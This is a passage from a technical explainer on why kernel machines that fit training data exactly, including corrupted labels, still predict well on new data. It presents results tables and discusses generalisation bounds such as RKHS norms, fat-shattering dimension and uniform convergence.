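| Dataset | Gaussian, exact fit | Gaussian, best epoch | Laplace, exact fit | Laplace, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.56 | 50.74 | 48.75 | 48.79 |
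| SVHN | 24.30 | 23.82 | 23.54 | 23.47 |
| TIMIT | 36.61 | 36.56 | 36.51 | 36.50 |
| HINT-S | 13.67 | 13.10 | 12.65 | 12.67 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 38.75 | 36.15 | 33.95 | 34.20 |

With the Laplace kernel, the exact fit's test error was at most 0.07 percentage points higher than the best epoch's, and on three datasets it was lower than at any earlier stage of training. With the Gaussian kernel, the exact fit was always slightly worse than the best epoch, by less than one point on five of the six datasets. Choosing the best epoch by its test error also overstates the benefit of early stopping, because in practice one has to decide when to stop without seeing the test labels.

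The last stage of fitting had little effect on test error, as in the Laplace run on CIFAR-10. After five epochs the machine classified every training image correctly and had a test error of 48.98 per cent. Over the next fifteen epochs the squared error on the training set fell by a factor of about 2,000, from 0.09 to 0.000044. The test error fell slightly, to 48.79 per cent, whereas on the classical account overfitting should have raised it.

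The exception was 20 Newsgroups with the Gaussian kernel. After 20 epochs the machine still misclassified 2.34 per cent of its training examples, but its test error was 36.15 per cent, compared with 38.75 per cent for the exact fit. The squared test error differed proportionally more, at 0.69 after 20 epochs and 0.96 for the exact fit. Test error was still falling at epoch 20, so its minimum may have been lower and the gap to the exact fit larger. The error did later rise, as the classical view predicts, so the paper's summary that interpolants were always "either optimal or close to optimal" is somewhat too favourable. HINT-S with the Gaussian kernel was a milder case, with a squared test error of 6.61 after 20 epochs and 7.26 for the exact fit.

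The early-stopped machines in the table were close to overfitted. On four of the six datasets, the best Gaussian machine misclassified less than 0.25% of its training examples. The researchers did not run ridge regression for comparison, but it is closely related to early stopping, so its results would probably not have been very different.

"Performing well" has a limited meaning here. A machine that gets 49 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs wrong does much better than guessing, which would get 90 per cent wrong, but it is too inaccurate to be useful. The machines that stopped early did just as badly, so exact fitting doesn't explain the errors. The numbers support the claim that, for a given kernel and a given description of the inputs, reaching zero training error usually does little harm to accuracy on new data.

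The researchers also show that an exact fit alone is weak evidence of how well a method will predict. They trained on MNIST subsets of different sizes and compared the kernel interpolants with nearest-neighbour classifiers.

| Method | Test error with 500 digits (%) | Test error with 15,000 digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, exact fit | 9.35 | 2.07 |
| Laplace kernel, exact fit | 11.27 | 2.39 |
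| One nearest neighbour | 14.55 | 4.60 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 16.68 | 4.32 |

With 15,000 digits, switching from nearest neighbour to a kernel machine, both of which fit the data exactly, roughly halved the error. Using five neighbours instead of one, which gives up the exact fit, changed the error by only 0.28 points. In this comparison, the choice between exactly fitting methods mattered far more than whether a method fit exactly.

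### How long it takes to fit random labels

Belkin and colleagues then gave the training examples random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done with networks, and counted the epochs until EigenPro reached zero classification error on the training set.

| Dataset | Laplace, true labels | Laplace, random labels | Gaussian, true labels | Gaussian, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 7 | 20 | 873 |
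| SVHN | 8 | 21 | 46 | 1,066 |
| TIMIT | 3 | 4 | 7 | 22 |

The authors wrote that the Laplace kernel needed "no more than twice" as many epochs to fit random labels as to fit the original ones. That holds for MNIST and TIMIT, but on SVHN the ratio is 2.6. The Gaussian kernel's ratios are much larger, at 44 on MNIST and 23 on SVHN. These epoch counts include the speed-up from EigenPro. If that speed-up was 10 to 40 times here too, ordinary SGD would have taken roughly 9,000 to 35,000 epochs to fit random labels on MNIST with the Gaussian kernel.

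The eigenvalues explain most of this. With true labels, neighbouring inputs usually agree, so much of what the machine has to fit lies in patterns with large eigenvalues. Random labels often differ between neighbours, which puts a lot of weight on patterns with small eigenvalues, which the Gaussian kernel fits most slowly. The ratio for the Gaussian on TIMIT was only about three, possibly because the true labels there are already noisy. The authors describe its speech sounds as much less certain than MNIST's digits.

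The two kernels therefore differ enormously in how easily they fit noise, and yet their test errors are similar. Belkin and colleagues inferred that good prediction depends on the structure of the kernel and has little to do with how optimisation proceeds. One might have thought that a method predicts well because it struggles to fit noise and so picks up the real patterns first. If that were the main reason, the Gaussian kernel should have had a clear advantage. The Laplace interpolant had the lower test error on five of the six datasets. (A year earlier, Ma and Belkin had written that the Laplace kernel seemed to do consistently worse than smoother kernels on real data.)

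The directly solved machines are stronger evidence for the same conclusion. Solving Kα = y involves no SGD, batches or stopping time, yet in most cases it gave nearly the same test error as 20 epochs of EigenPro. The choice of loss function can't explain the results either. According to the paper, any strictly convex loss leads to the same interpolant, because each is minimized when the predictions match the labels.

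The researchers conjectured that the two kernels predicted well because both measure similarity using only the distance between inputs. Their experiments did not test this, since they tried no kernel without that property.

The argument is also harder to apply to neural networks than to kernel machines. A kernel machine that starts from zero can reach only one exact fit, so the optimiser can affect only how quickly it gets there. A network can reach many exact fits, and the optimiser may well influence which one it finds. The authors allowed for this when they suggested that a network's inductive bias comes from its structure combined with algorithms such as SGD.

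### What the comparison with networks rests on

Despite its title, the 2018 paper reports no network training of its own and takes its evidence about networks from other researchers, chiefly Zhang and colleagues. It draws two parallels between networks and kernel machines. Both can predict well after fitting every training label, and both ReLU networks and Laplace kernel machines can fit random labels in a few times as many epochs as true ones. The second parallel is loose because the kernel machines fitted random labels on MNIST, SVHN and TIMIT, while the networks fitted them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

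The 2018 paper contains no neural network curve, though two later talks by Belkin can give the impression that it does. A slide in *From Classical Statistics to Modern ML* shows a curve marked "Neural net" next to the two kernels and credits the 2018 paper. In *Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization* (2019), Belkin called the network results "similar, slightly worse". Neither talk gives the network's architecture or training details. When Belkin reprinted the paper's figure in his 2021 review, it showed only the kernels and the best achievable error. Because the network curve's origin is unknown, it can't count as evidence from the 2018 experiments.

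Early stopping could matter more for neural networks than for kernel machines. Zhang and colleagues saw no potential benefit from it on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet their unregularised network reached a test accuracy of 63.16 per cent during training and finished at 59.80 per cent. This 3.4-point drop is larger than any in the kernel table. At the April 2018 talk, a listener objected that people who train networks see test error rise all the time. Belkin replied that he never saw a significant rise with kernels, and that it might well be specific to deep networks, which combine many different things.

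CIFAR-10 allows a rough comparison of test errors. All the models in the table fitted their training labels, and none used weight decay or altered copies of the images.

| Model | Source | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | Belkin and colleagues | 51.56 |
| Fully connected network, 1 hidden layer | Zhang and colleagues | 49.49 |
| Laplace kernel | Belkin and colleagues | 48.75 |
| Fully connected network, 3 hidden layers | Zhang and colleagues | 47.61 |
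| Gaussian kernel | Zhang and colleagues | 46 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | Zhang and colleagues | 23.93 |
| Inception (convolutional) | Zhang and colleagues | 14.25 |

The error rates of the kernel machines and the fully connected networks are within six percentage points of each other. The convolutional networks make between a quarter and a half as many errors as the others.

The kernel machines and the neural networks received different inputs, so small differences between their results mean little. Belkin and colleagues used 1,024 greyscale values per image. Zhang and colleagues cropped colour images to 28 × 28 pixels, which gave their networks 2,352 values per image, and normalised each image separately. Colour probably helps to tell a frog from a deer, so the 2018 kernel machines may have been at a disadvantage. The results for the two Gaussian kernels in the table differ by more than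 five points, which gives some idea of how much such choices can matter.

We would expect the fully connected networks to predict about as well as the kernel machines, because neither has built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the distances between images unchanged, so a Gaussian or Laplace kernel machine makes exactly the same predictions. A convolutional network does have built-in information about neighbouring pixels, and the rearrangement would destroy the edges and textures that its filters can detect.

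Belkin reported that kernel machines came closer to deep networks on speech. In the April 2018 talk, he gave an error of 32 per cent on TIMIT for a kernel machine that EigenPro had trained in about 20 minutes, compared with 32.4 per cent for a deep network. He offered this as evidence that kernel machines can handle large datasets, and said they had become competitive with networks on problems without convolutional structure.

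In a footnote to the 2018 paper, Belkin and colleagues conjectured that fully connected networks have inductive biases similar to those of kernel methods. They added that convolutional networks seem to have strong biases of their own that suit images and are useful even without labelled data. The CIFAR-10 figures fit this conjecture but support it only weakly, because two models can each misclassify half the images without misclassifying the same ones, and neither group compared predictions image by image.

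The large gap in the table also may not reflect a general difference between kernels and networks. Zhang and colleagues' Gaussian kernel came within three points of Inception when it was applied to the outputs of random convolutional filters, even though it used no learned features.

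## What happened when training labels were deliberately corrupted?

Classical theory could still explain why the kernel machines predicted well if very few of the original labels were wrong. To rule out this explanation, Belkin and colleagues replaced some of the labels in both the training and test data with random ones, so that no predictor could be perfect. Belkin later wrote that the kernel experiments made the classical explanations "implausible, if not outright impossible".

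### The lowest possible error on corrupted labels

Suppose an experimenter picks a fraction ε of the examples at random and redraws each of their labels uniformly from the k classes. Take any classifier with error rate e on clean test labels. On a redrawn example, its prediction matches the new label with probability 1/k, whatever it predicts, so it is wrong with probability (k − 1)/k. On the other examples it is wrong at its usual rate. Its error on the corrupted test labels is therefore

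ε(k − 1)/k + (1 − ε)e.

This increases with e, so the best classifier for clean labels is also the best for corrupted ones. Substituting the clean Bayes risk for e gives the Bayes risk for corrupted labels. The table shows this risk, in per cent, for three cases from the 2018 experiments.

| Labels redrawn | Ten classes, clean Bayes risk 0 | Two classes, clean Bayes risk 0 | Two classes, clean Bayes risk 15.9 |
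|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 16.2 |
| 10% | 9 | 5 | 19.3 |
| 80% | 72 | 40 | 43.2 |
| Random guessing | 90 | 50 | 50 |

By the same formula, subtracting ε(k − 1)/k from the error rate on corrupted labels and then dividing by 1 − ε gives the error rate on clean ones. Corruption therefore shrinks the differences between classifiers' error rates. At ε = 80 per cent, a difference of one percentage point on corrupted labels corresponds to five points on clean labels, so a classifier whose error rate on corrupted labels is very close to the Bayes risk can still make a fair number of avoidable mistakes.

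### Two artificial tasks

The clean Bayes risk is unknown for real data, so the researchers also built two tasks where they could calculate it. Each input has 50 coordinates, and only the first depends on the label. In the separable task, the first coordinate comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 0 for one class and 10 for the other. The remaining 49 coordinates are random numbers between −1 and 1. The best rule checks whether the first coordinate is above or below 5, and it is wrong about three times in ten million.

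Some Gaussian kernel machines were trained only until their classification error on the training set reached zero, and exact interpolants were computed for comparison. The first group's remaining squared error might have protected it from the noise, but the two groups performed almost identically.

With 1 per cent label noise, both machines had a test error of about 1 per cent, which Belkin and colleagues call the Bayes optimal level. Their formula, which assumes that the corrupted labels are redrawn at random, gives 0.5 per cent for two classes. If they did redraw 1 per cent of the labels, the machines made about twice as many errors as necessary. Copying the label of the nearest training point would do equally badly, since the copied label and the test label would each be wrong 0.5 per cent of the time. If they instead switched 1 per cent of the labels to the opposite class, the minimum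 error is 1 per cent. The discrepancy is small, but it makes this run poor evidence of near-optimal prediction. At 10 per cent noise, Belkin and colleagues describe the machines as slightly less accurate than the best possible classifier.

In the overlapping task, the two means are only two standard deviations apart. The best classifier now puts the threshold halfway between them and is wrong 15.9 per cent of the time, even without added noise. The interpolating machine stayed within 5 percentage points of the Bayes risk, with and without added noise. That is a wide margin, because an error of 20.9 per cent instead of 15.9 would mean almost a third more mistakes, and at 80 per cent corruption the best classifier is only 6.8 points better than a coin flip.

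### MNIST and TIMIT

Belkin and colleagues added label noise to two real datasets. The original labels are nearly all unambiguous in MNIST, but many are ambiguous in the speech dataset TIMIT. Test error rose gradually on both as the noise increased. Adding 1 per cent label noise to MNIST greatly increased the norm of the fitted function but had little effect on its accuracy.

The paper's standard was that test error should rise by no more than the noise level. This is reasonably strict for MNIST. At 10 per cent noise, the error of a Gaussian machine with a clean error of about 2 per cent would rise by 8.8 points even if the wrong training labels did no harm, which leaves a margin of only 1.2 points. The standard is more lenient for TIMIT. The error of a machine that gets 36.6 per cent of the original labels wrong would rise by only 6.3 points on the same basis, so the wrong training labels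 could add another 3.7 points and the machine would still meet the standard.

They also trained both kernel machines on MNIST and the overlapping task at much higher noise levels, up to 80 per cent. Test error stayed close to the Bayes risk, and accuracy stayed well above chance. For MNIST, the researchers took the clean Bayes risk to be zero, so the lowest possible error at 80 per cent corruption was 72 per cent. Because of the fivefold shrinkage, a test error of 74 per cent, for example, would mean misclassifying 10 per cent of cleanly labelled digits. Such a machine would still have extracted most of the signal despite fitting every training label, 72 per cent of which were wrong.

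### How much the wrong labels cost

The clearest numbers come from a smaller comparison on MNIST, with 15,000 training digits and 10 per cent of the labels redrawn. The "harmless" column applies the formula to each method's own clean error to give the error it would have had if training on wrong labels had done no damage and only the wrong test labels had raised its error.

| Method | Fits every label | Clean labels (%) | 10% noise, if harmless (%) | 10% noise, observed (%) | Cost (points) |
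|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace kernel | Yes | 2.39 | 11.2 | 11.41 | 0.3 |
| Gaussian kernel | Yes | 2.07 | 10.9 | 12.16 | 1.3 |
| One nearest neighbour | Yes | 4.60 | 13.1 | 21.21 | 8.1 |
| Five nearest neighbours | No | 4.32 | 12.9 | 13.06 | 0.2 |

With the usual 10,000 test digits, chance alone shifts such error rates by about 0.3 points, so the Laplace machine's loss of accuracy is indistinguishable from zero. It was about as robust to wrong labels as five nearest neighbours, even though it reproduced every wrong label in the training set. Five nearest neighbours doesn't have to reproduce a wrong label, so the other neighbours can outvote it.

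One nearest neighbour shows how much an exact fit to corrupted labels can increase error. It copies the label of the closest training example, and that label is wrong 9 per cent of the time. Applying the formula once, to account for the corrupted training labels, raises the calculated error on clean test digits from 4.6 to 13.1 per cent. Applying it again, to account for the corrupted test labels, gives 20.8 per cent, close to the observed 21.2.

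The two kernels differ more than their raw test errors suggest. With the errors converted back to clean labels, the Laplace machine's error rose from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent and the Gaussian's from 2.1 to 3.5, so the Gaussian went from being the more accurate kernel to the less accurate one. The Gaussian also takes far longer to fit random labels, but this did not protect it once it had fitted the noise completely.

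The same calculation for smaller training sets shows how the cost, in percentage points, changes with the amount of data.

| Training digits | Laplace | Gaussian | One neighbour | Five neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,500 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| 3,000 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| 7,500 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 0.5 |
| 15,000 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 8.1 | 0.2 |

More data helped the Laplace machine until there was almost nothing left to gain. The Gaussian's cost stopped falling at about 3,000 digits, and one nearest neighbour never improved. (Whether these costs eventually vanish with unlimited data is a question for the theory of benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting.)

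### Networks that looked immune to noise

In Zhang and colleagues' partial-corruption experiment, test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported a more optimistic result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept all the correctly labelled examples and added α randomly labelled ones for each. With α = 100 on MNIST, a four-layer convolutional network still classified 91 per cent of clean test digits correctly, although only about 11 per cent of its training labels were right. On CIFAR-10 with α = 10, a 101-layer network reached 85 per cent test accuracy.

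These networks could not have fitted their data exactly, because Rolnick and colleagues made the noisy examples by reusing the same images under conflicting labels. With α = 100, each digit appeared 101 times. The best fit is to predict each image's most common label, which will usually be the right one. In a check with 2,500 clean labels, noisy examples made from fresh images gave almost the same accuracy, so the robustness does not depend on the repetition. The networks still needed enough clean examples, and reaching 90 per cent accuracy took about 2,000 of them at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50.

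*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks approach the Bayes risk as data grows, even with wrong labels spread evenly among K classes. The result holds if less than a fraction (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, because the correct label is then still the most common one for each kind of input. But the theorem assumes that the network's estimated class probabilities converge to the true ones, which may not hold for a network trained until it reproduces every noisy label.

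### Networks that fit every wrong label

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, flipped a share of the training labels, trained such networks until they had fitted every label, and measured error on clean test labels. They used large convolutional networks on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles), on the ten-class original, and on the digits 0 and 1 from SVHN. They also trained fully connected networks on a two-class version of MNIST. More training data did not remove the error caused by the flipped labels. As the training sets grew, the plots of test error against the share of flipped labels approached straight lines with a slope of about one, so flipping 10 per cent of the labels led to roughly 10 per cent test error.

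Dividing the added error on clean digits by the share of wrong labels puts the 2018 results on the same scale. For each percentage point of wrong labels, the Laplace machine lost about 0.03 points of accuracy, the Gaussian machine about 0.16, and one nearest neighbour 1.0, the same as the networks. Under evenly spread noise, networks trained to an exact fit appear to lose several times as much accuracy as the 2018 kernel machines. The comparison is indirect because the tasks and training sets differed, but the gap is probably too large for those differences to explain fully.

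Networks that fit corrupted labels also resemble one-nearest-neighbour classifiers in how their errors are distributed. In *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020), the researchers labelled 30 per cent of the cats in CIFAR-10 as objects, then trained a network to separate animals from objects. The network fitted all these labels and misclassified about 30 per cent of the test cats, but its accuracy on other animals was largely unaffected, even though the labels did not identify which animals were cats. In another experiment, they gave images from one class the label of another with probability p. The best possible classifier would keep predicting the original class until p reached one half. The network's errors instead rose roughly in proportion to p, as if it were picking a label at random from those of similar training images rather than the most common one.

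Nakkiran and Bansal also found this in a Gaussian kernel machine trained on MNIST. Without regularisation, it reproduced the label noise on test digits, and regularisation brought it closer to the best classifier. Their noise was much harsher than the noise in the 2018 table, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. In the CIFAR-10 version, each class kept its correct label 50 per cent of the time, took one particular wrong label 30 per cent of the time and took another 20 per cent of the time. The MNIST noise was of the same type. The correct label leads the most common wrong one by only 20 points under this noise. When 10 per cent of labels are redrawn evenly among ten classes, it leads by 90 points, so small errors in the fitted function rarely change the predicted class. When 80 per cent are redrawn this way, the lead is again only 20 points, and the fivefold shrinkage could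 hide a real loss in the 2018 results at that noise level.

Averaging across models undoes much of the damage from corrupted labels. Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks voting as a group came much closer to the best classifier than single networks did. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) reports the same for a range of methods, including networks and Gaussian kernel machines, on five small datasets. A majority vote of 12 copies, each trained on a random half of the training pool with fresh noise, always beat a single copy. On handwritten digits, the advantage grew from 2.7 points without noise to 15 points with 30 per cent noise. Among the methods that fitted their noisy labels, clean test error ranged from 4 to 50 per cent, so an exact fit is a poor guide to how badly noise has affected a model.

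### Does it help to stop before fitting the noise?

Stopping training early made little difference for the 2018 kernel machines, but Mallinar and colleagues found that it mattered a lot for networks. On the SVHN digits, networks stopped at the best point in training approached zero test error as the training set grew, even with considerable label noise. Fully trained networks did not.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found a different pattern when they trained networks to distinguish 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs and added 1,400 pictures of cars with random cat or dog labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the cars. Larger, deeper ones reached their lowest test error only after fitting every car's label, and barely got worse afterwards. Learning arbitrary labels for cars need not interfere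 with recognising cats, so the researchers repeated the experiment with random labels on cats and dogs themselves. The deeper networks still got worse by less than the shallow ones, though some lost accuracy noticeably under one of the two training methods.

The disagreement may come from the size of the training sets, which had at most 9,216 images in the 2026 experiments, or from how far training went. The 2026 networks trained with squared error still had nonzero training loss at the end, so they were overfitted in the 2018 sense but not interpolating. The noise may still have done harm where the test error curve was flat late in training, because the level at which test error settled varied substantially with the conditions, including the share of random labels.

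Boncoraglio and Zdeborová ran Gaussian kernel machines on the same kind of data and found that the outcome depended on the kernel's width. At some widths, test error rose clearly as the machine fitted the random labels, and at others it hardly changed. Belkin and colleagues had tuned their widths by cross-validation, so their small losses would not necessarily hold for an arbitrary width.

On some tasks, kernel machines lose more than networks do. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) compares networks with recursive feature machines, which are kernel machines that adjust their measure of similarity during training. The task was modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. With 32 per cent of the training labels wrong, the networks' test performance was 68 points higher than that of the recursive feature machines. But on this task, an ordinary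 Laplace kernel coped with wrong labels once it had a suitable description of the inputs. When given the features that a network had learned at 16 per cent noise, it did better than the network itself and was close to perfect at every noise level tested.

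## Why could existing generalisation bounds not explain the results?

In 2018, most guarantees for kernel machines depended on the RKHS norm of the fitted function. Belkin and colleagues give their general form as

|training loss − expected loss| ≤ C₁ + C₂‖f‖^α / n^β,

where C₁, C₂, α and β are non-negative constants. A common case is a multiple of ‖f‖/√n. Such a bound is useful if the norm stays small as the number of training examples n grows. For the Gaussian kernel and noisy labels, Belkin and colleagues proved that the norm instead grows almost exponentially.

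### Opposite labels on neighbouring points

Label noise gives nearby inputs opposite labels. If two training inputs have similarity k and labels +1 and −1, the interpolant's squared norm is 2/(1 − k), which grows without limit as the inputs approach each other. The table gives the squared norm for points spaced 0.1 apart on a line, with both kernels at width 1.

| Labels, in order | Laplace kernel | Gaussian kernel |
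|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| +1, −1 | 21 | 401 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 41 | 80,400 |

With the Laplace kernel, each change of label adds about 20 to the squared norm, because in one dimension the norm depends only on the function's size and slope. The Gaussian norm also penalises higher derivatives, which are very large for a function that must fall and rise again within a distance of 0.2. The second change of label therefore multiplies the squared Gaussian norm by 200.

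More data also brings the points closer together. Fitting two points that are 0.01 apart and have opposite labels requires a squared norm of 201 with the Laplace kernel and about 40,000 with the Gaussian.

### The lower bound on the norm

The theorem in the 2018 paper extends this to any number of points in d dimensions. The inputs come from a bounded region, and on some part of it the label is not fully determined by the input. A function h fits the data with margin t if yᵢh(xᵢ) > t > 0 for the training examples. The margin is necessary because dividing h by a large number would shrink its norm without changing any of its signs. With high probability, every function in the Gaussian kernel's space that fits the data in this way satisfies

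‖h‖ > A·exp(B·n^(1/d)),

where A and B are positive constants that depend on t. The result holds for any training algorithm and any loss function. It also covers some other smooth kernels, but not the Laplace.

The proof uses the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. For a number γ > 0, a class of functions γ-shatters a set of inputs if there are thresholds sᵢ, one for each input xᵢ, such that, for every way of labelling the inputs plus or minus, some function in the class is above sᵢ + γ at all the pluses and below sᵢ − γ at all the minuses. The fat-shattering dimension is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters.

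Belkin (2018), in *Approximation beats concentration?*, showed that this dimension is at most of order logᵈ(R/γ) for the functions with norm below R. Functions in the Gaussian kernel's space are so smooth that their values at m well-spread points determine them everywhere to within about R·exp(−C·m^(1/d)), for some constant C. This error falls below γ when m is of order logᵈ(R/γ). Every function in the class is then within γ of an m-dimensional linear space, which can shatter only about m points.

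The theorem then follows in four steps:

1. Measure error by max(0, t − y·f(x)), which is zero when f clears the margin. Noisy labels keep the expected value of this loss away from zero for every function. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong throughout the region, for example, it is at least 0.2t.
2. Take all functions with norm below R, and let V be their fat-shattering dimension. A standard uniform convergence result puts the training loss of all of them within C₁γ + C₂√(V/n) of their expected loss.
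3. Suppose one of these functions clears the margin on every training example. Its training loss is zero but its expected loss is not, so with γ small enough, V must be at least a constant times n.
4. V is at most of order logᵈ(R/γ), so log(R/γ) must be at least of order n^(1/d), and R must be at least of order exp(B·n^(1/d)).

The paper's definition requires the margin on only a fixed share of the training examples, but step 3 uses it on all of them. This makes no difference for interpolants, because they have yᵢh(xᵢ) = 1 on every training example.

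Substituting this lower bound into the general formula gives a nearly exponential function of n divided by a power of n, so the generalisation bound diverges as n grows. With two input dimensions, A = B = 1 and a generalisation bound of ‖f‖/√n, its value is at least 2,200 for 100 examples and 24 million for 400.

A few bounds depend on the norm R only through its logarithm. Belkin derived one of order log^(d/2)(nR)/√n. If R grows like exp(B·n^(1/d)), the numerator grows like √n, so the bound approaches a constant instead of zero. Belkin and colleagues add that all the logarithmic bounds they knew of include a non-zero accuracy parameter and so do not apply to interpolants.

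### How much the theorem shows in high dimensions

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the bound depends on n^(1/784), which rises only from 1.006 to 1.014 as n goes from 100 to 60,000. If B were 1, the lower bound on the norm would rise by less than 1 per cent. The theorem does not give the values of A and B, so it is almost uninformative about MNIST unless the images effectively occupy far fewer dimensions, which Belkin notes is possible.

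A weaker argument works in high dimensions because it uses an older limit on the fat-shattering dimension, of order R²/γ², which does not depend on d and applies to many kernels. Using this limit in step 4 gives a norm of at least order √n, so a bound of ‖f‖/√n cannot shrink to zero. For the Laplace kernel, the norm can grow faster. If n evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 have random labels, about half of the neighbouring pairs have different labels, and each such pair adds about 2n to the squared norm. The norm is then about n, and ‖f‖/√n grows like √n.

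For the real datasets, though, the case against norm-based bounds depends mainly on measurements. Belkin and colleagues measured the norms of Gaussian kernel machines on the two artificial tasks and on two real datasets, MNIST and TIMIT.

| Data | Noise in the original labels | Effect of added noise on the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Separable artificial task | Almost none | More than ten times larger with 1% noise |
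| MNIST | Very little | Much larger with 1% noise |
| Overlapping artificial task | Substantial | Little change |
| TIMIT | Probably substantial | Little change with 10% noise |

When noise was added to the separable task, test error rose only to about 1 per cent, while the norm, and therefore any bound proportional to it, grew more than tenfold. On TIMIT, accuracy fell roughly in line with the added noise, but the norm barely changed. Even without added noise, the exact interpolant on the separable task had a larger norm than the machine whose training stopped at zero classification error, but the two predicted equally well.

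The norms also rose quickly with the number of examples, as the theorem suggests, but this does not show that they grew exponentially. The equations for the exact interpolants were numerically unstable, so the authors treat the norms they report for these interpolants as lower limits.

### Why any useful bound must track the noise

A different measure of capacity might behave better than the norm, but a useful bound for an interpolant would still have to lie between the Bayes risk and chance. In his 2021 review, Belkin considers a two-class problem that is noise-free until a fraction q of the labels is redrawn at random. The Bayes risk is then q/2 and chance is 1/2, so the bound's constants have to be accurate to within a factor of 1/q, which is only 1.25 when q = 0.8. Typical bounds contain logarithms and multipliers much larger than that.

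Belkin also found it hard to see how a capacity term could depend on the noise level in the right way. This part of the argument is less convincing, because capacity can depend on the training labels, which contain information about the noise. The jump in the norm on MNIST is an example. Belkin accepts that a capacity term based on something like cross-validation might work, but he questions whether that would count as a useful generalisation bound. It would come close to measuring the test error and do little to explain it.

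### The case against uniform convergence

Norm-based bounds for neural networks had a similar problem, even without label noise. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks on MNIST subsets of different sizes (n) until 99 per cent of the examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), but two published bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At those rates, ten times as much data cuts the error by almost two thirds and makes the bounds nearly five times larger. These networks were trained on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

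Nagarajan and Kolter blamed uniform convergence itself and built a simple linear classifier to show why. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label, and very many noise coordinates, which are random and symmetric around zero. Gradient descent sets the weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

In this set-up, the signal contributes about 4 to the output in favour of the correct label. On a new input, the noise coordinates are nearly at right angles to the noise stored in the weights. They therefore contribute almost nothing, and the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the noise coordinates contribute about 32, because the weights contain a copy of that input's own noise. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input changes the output in favour of the correct label to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier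 gets the whole altered dataset wrong.

The altered dataset is as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound has to cover every typical dataset together with every classifier that training typically produces, so it has to cover this classifier on the altered dataset. The classifier's expected error is close to 0, but its error on that dataset is 1, so the bound must be nearly 1. Narrowing the class to the classifiers that gradient descent finds does not help, even though all of them predict well. The researchers found the same failure in a ReLU network trained to separate points on two concentric spheres.

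Bartlett and Long (2020) point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that this failure is harmless. In the example, a good classifier looks bad on one dataset, whereas a guarantee of good predictions only has to rule out a bad classifier looking good. Nagarajan and Kolter had acknowledged that their result applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit errors in both directions, but argued that existing proof techniques nearly always give such bounds.

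Bartlett and Long then proved a limit on error bounds for minimum-norm linear regression. They considered bounds on the excess error (the error above the Bayes risk) that depend only on the fitted function, the number of examples and the confidence level. The bounds must also hold for a broad range of distributions and not get much worse when the amount of data grows slightly. For every such bound, there are distributions on which the true excess error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n while the bound, for most sample sizes, often stays above a fixed constant.

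The proof compares two situations. In the first, inputs come from a continuous distribution, so new inputs never repeat training inputs, and fitting the noise does little harm. In the second, inputs come from a finite list whose length is a fixed multiple of n. New inputs then often coincide with training inputs, where the interpolant reproduces the noise in the training labels and its expected squared error is twice the noise variance. After a suitable adjustment for repeated inputs, the fitted functions have the same distribution in both situations. A bound calculated from the fitted function therefore also has the same distribution in both, so if it is high enough for the finite list, it is too high for the continuous distribution.

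Belkin later cited this theorem as proof that no good bounds can exist for a broad range of models. That claim is stronger than the theorem, which does not rule out bounds that use other information, such as the training error or assumptions about the inputs.

### Low norm together with an exact fit

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, quote Belkin as saying in a 2019 talk that there were no uniform bounds tight enough to explain interpolation "and no reason they should exist". They looked for such a bound in a linear regression problem with a few useful features and very many junk features, where the minimum-norm interpolant is known to approach the Bayes risk.

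Their first results agreed with Belkin. Among all functions whose norm is no larger than the interpolant's, the worst gap between training and expected error goes to infinity as the amount of data grows. This class includes many functions that do not fit the data. When the researchers kept only functions with zero training error, the worst expected error approached the Bayes risk. If the norm may be up to 10 per cent larger than the minimum, the worst error approaches 1.21 times the Bayes risk, because it grows with the square of the norm. In this problem, a low norm and an exact fit together guarantee good predictions, though neither does so alone.

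Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression with Gaussian inputs in general. With high probability, every linear function with weights of norm at most B and zero training error satisfies

expected squared error ≤ (1 + γ)·B²·E‖x‖² / n,

where E‖x‖² is the average squared length of an input and γ shrinks to zero as n grows. They also showed that, under suitable conditions, the smallest norm of an exact fit is at most about

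‖w*‖ + σ√(n / E‖x‖²),

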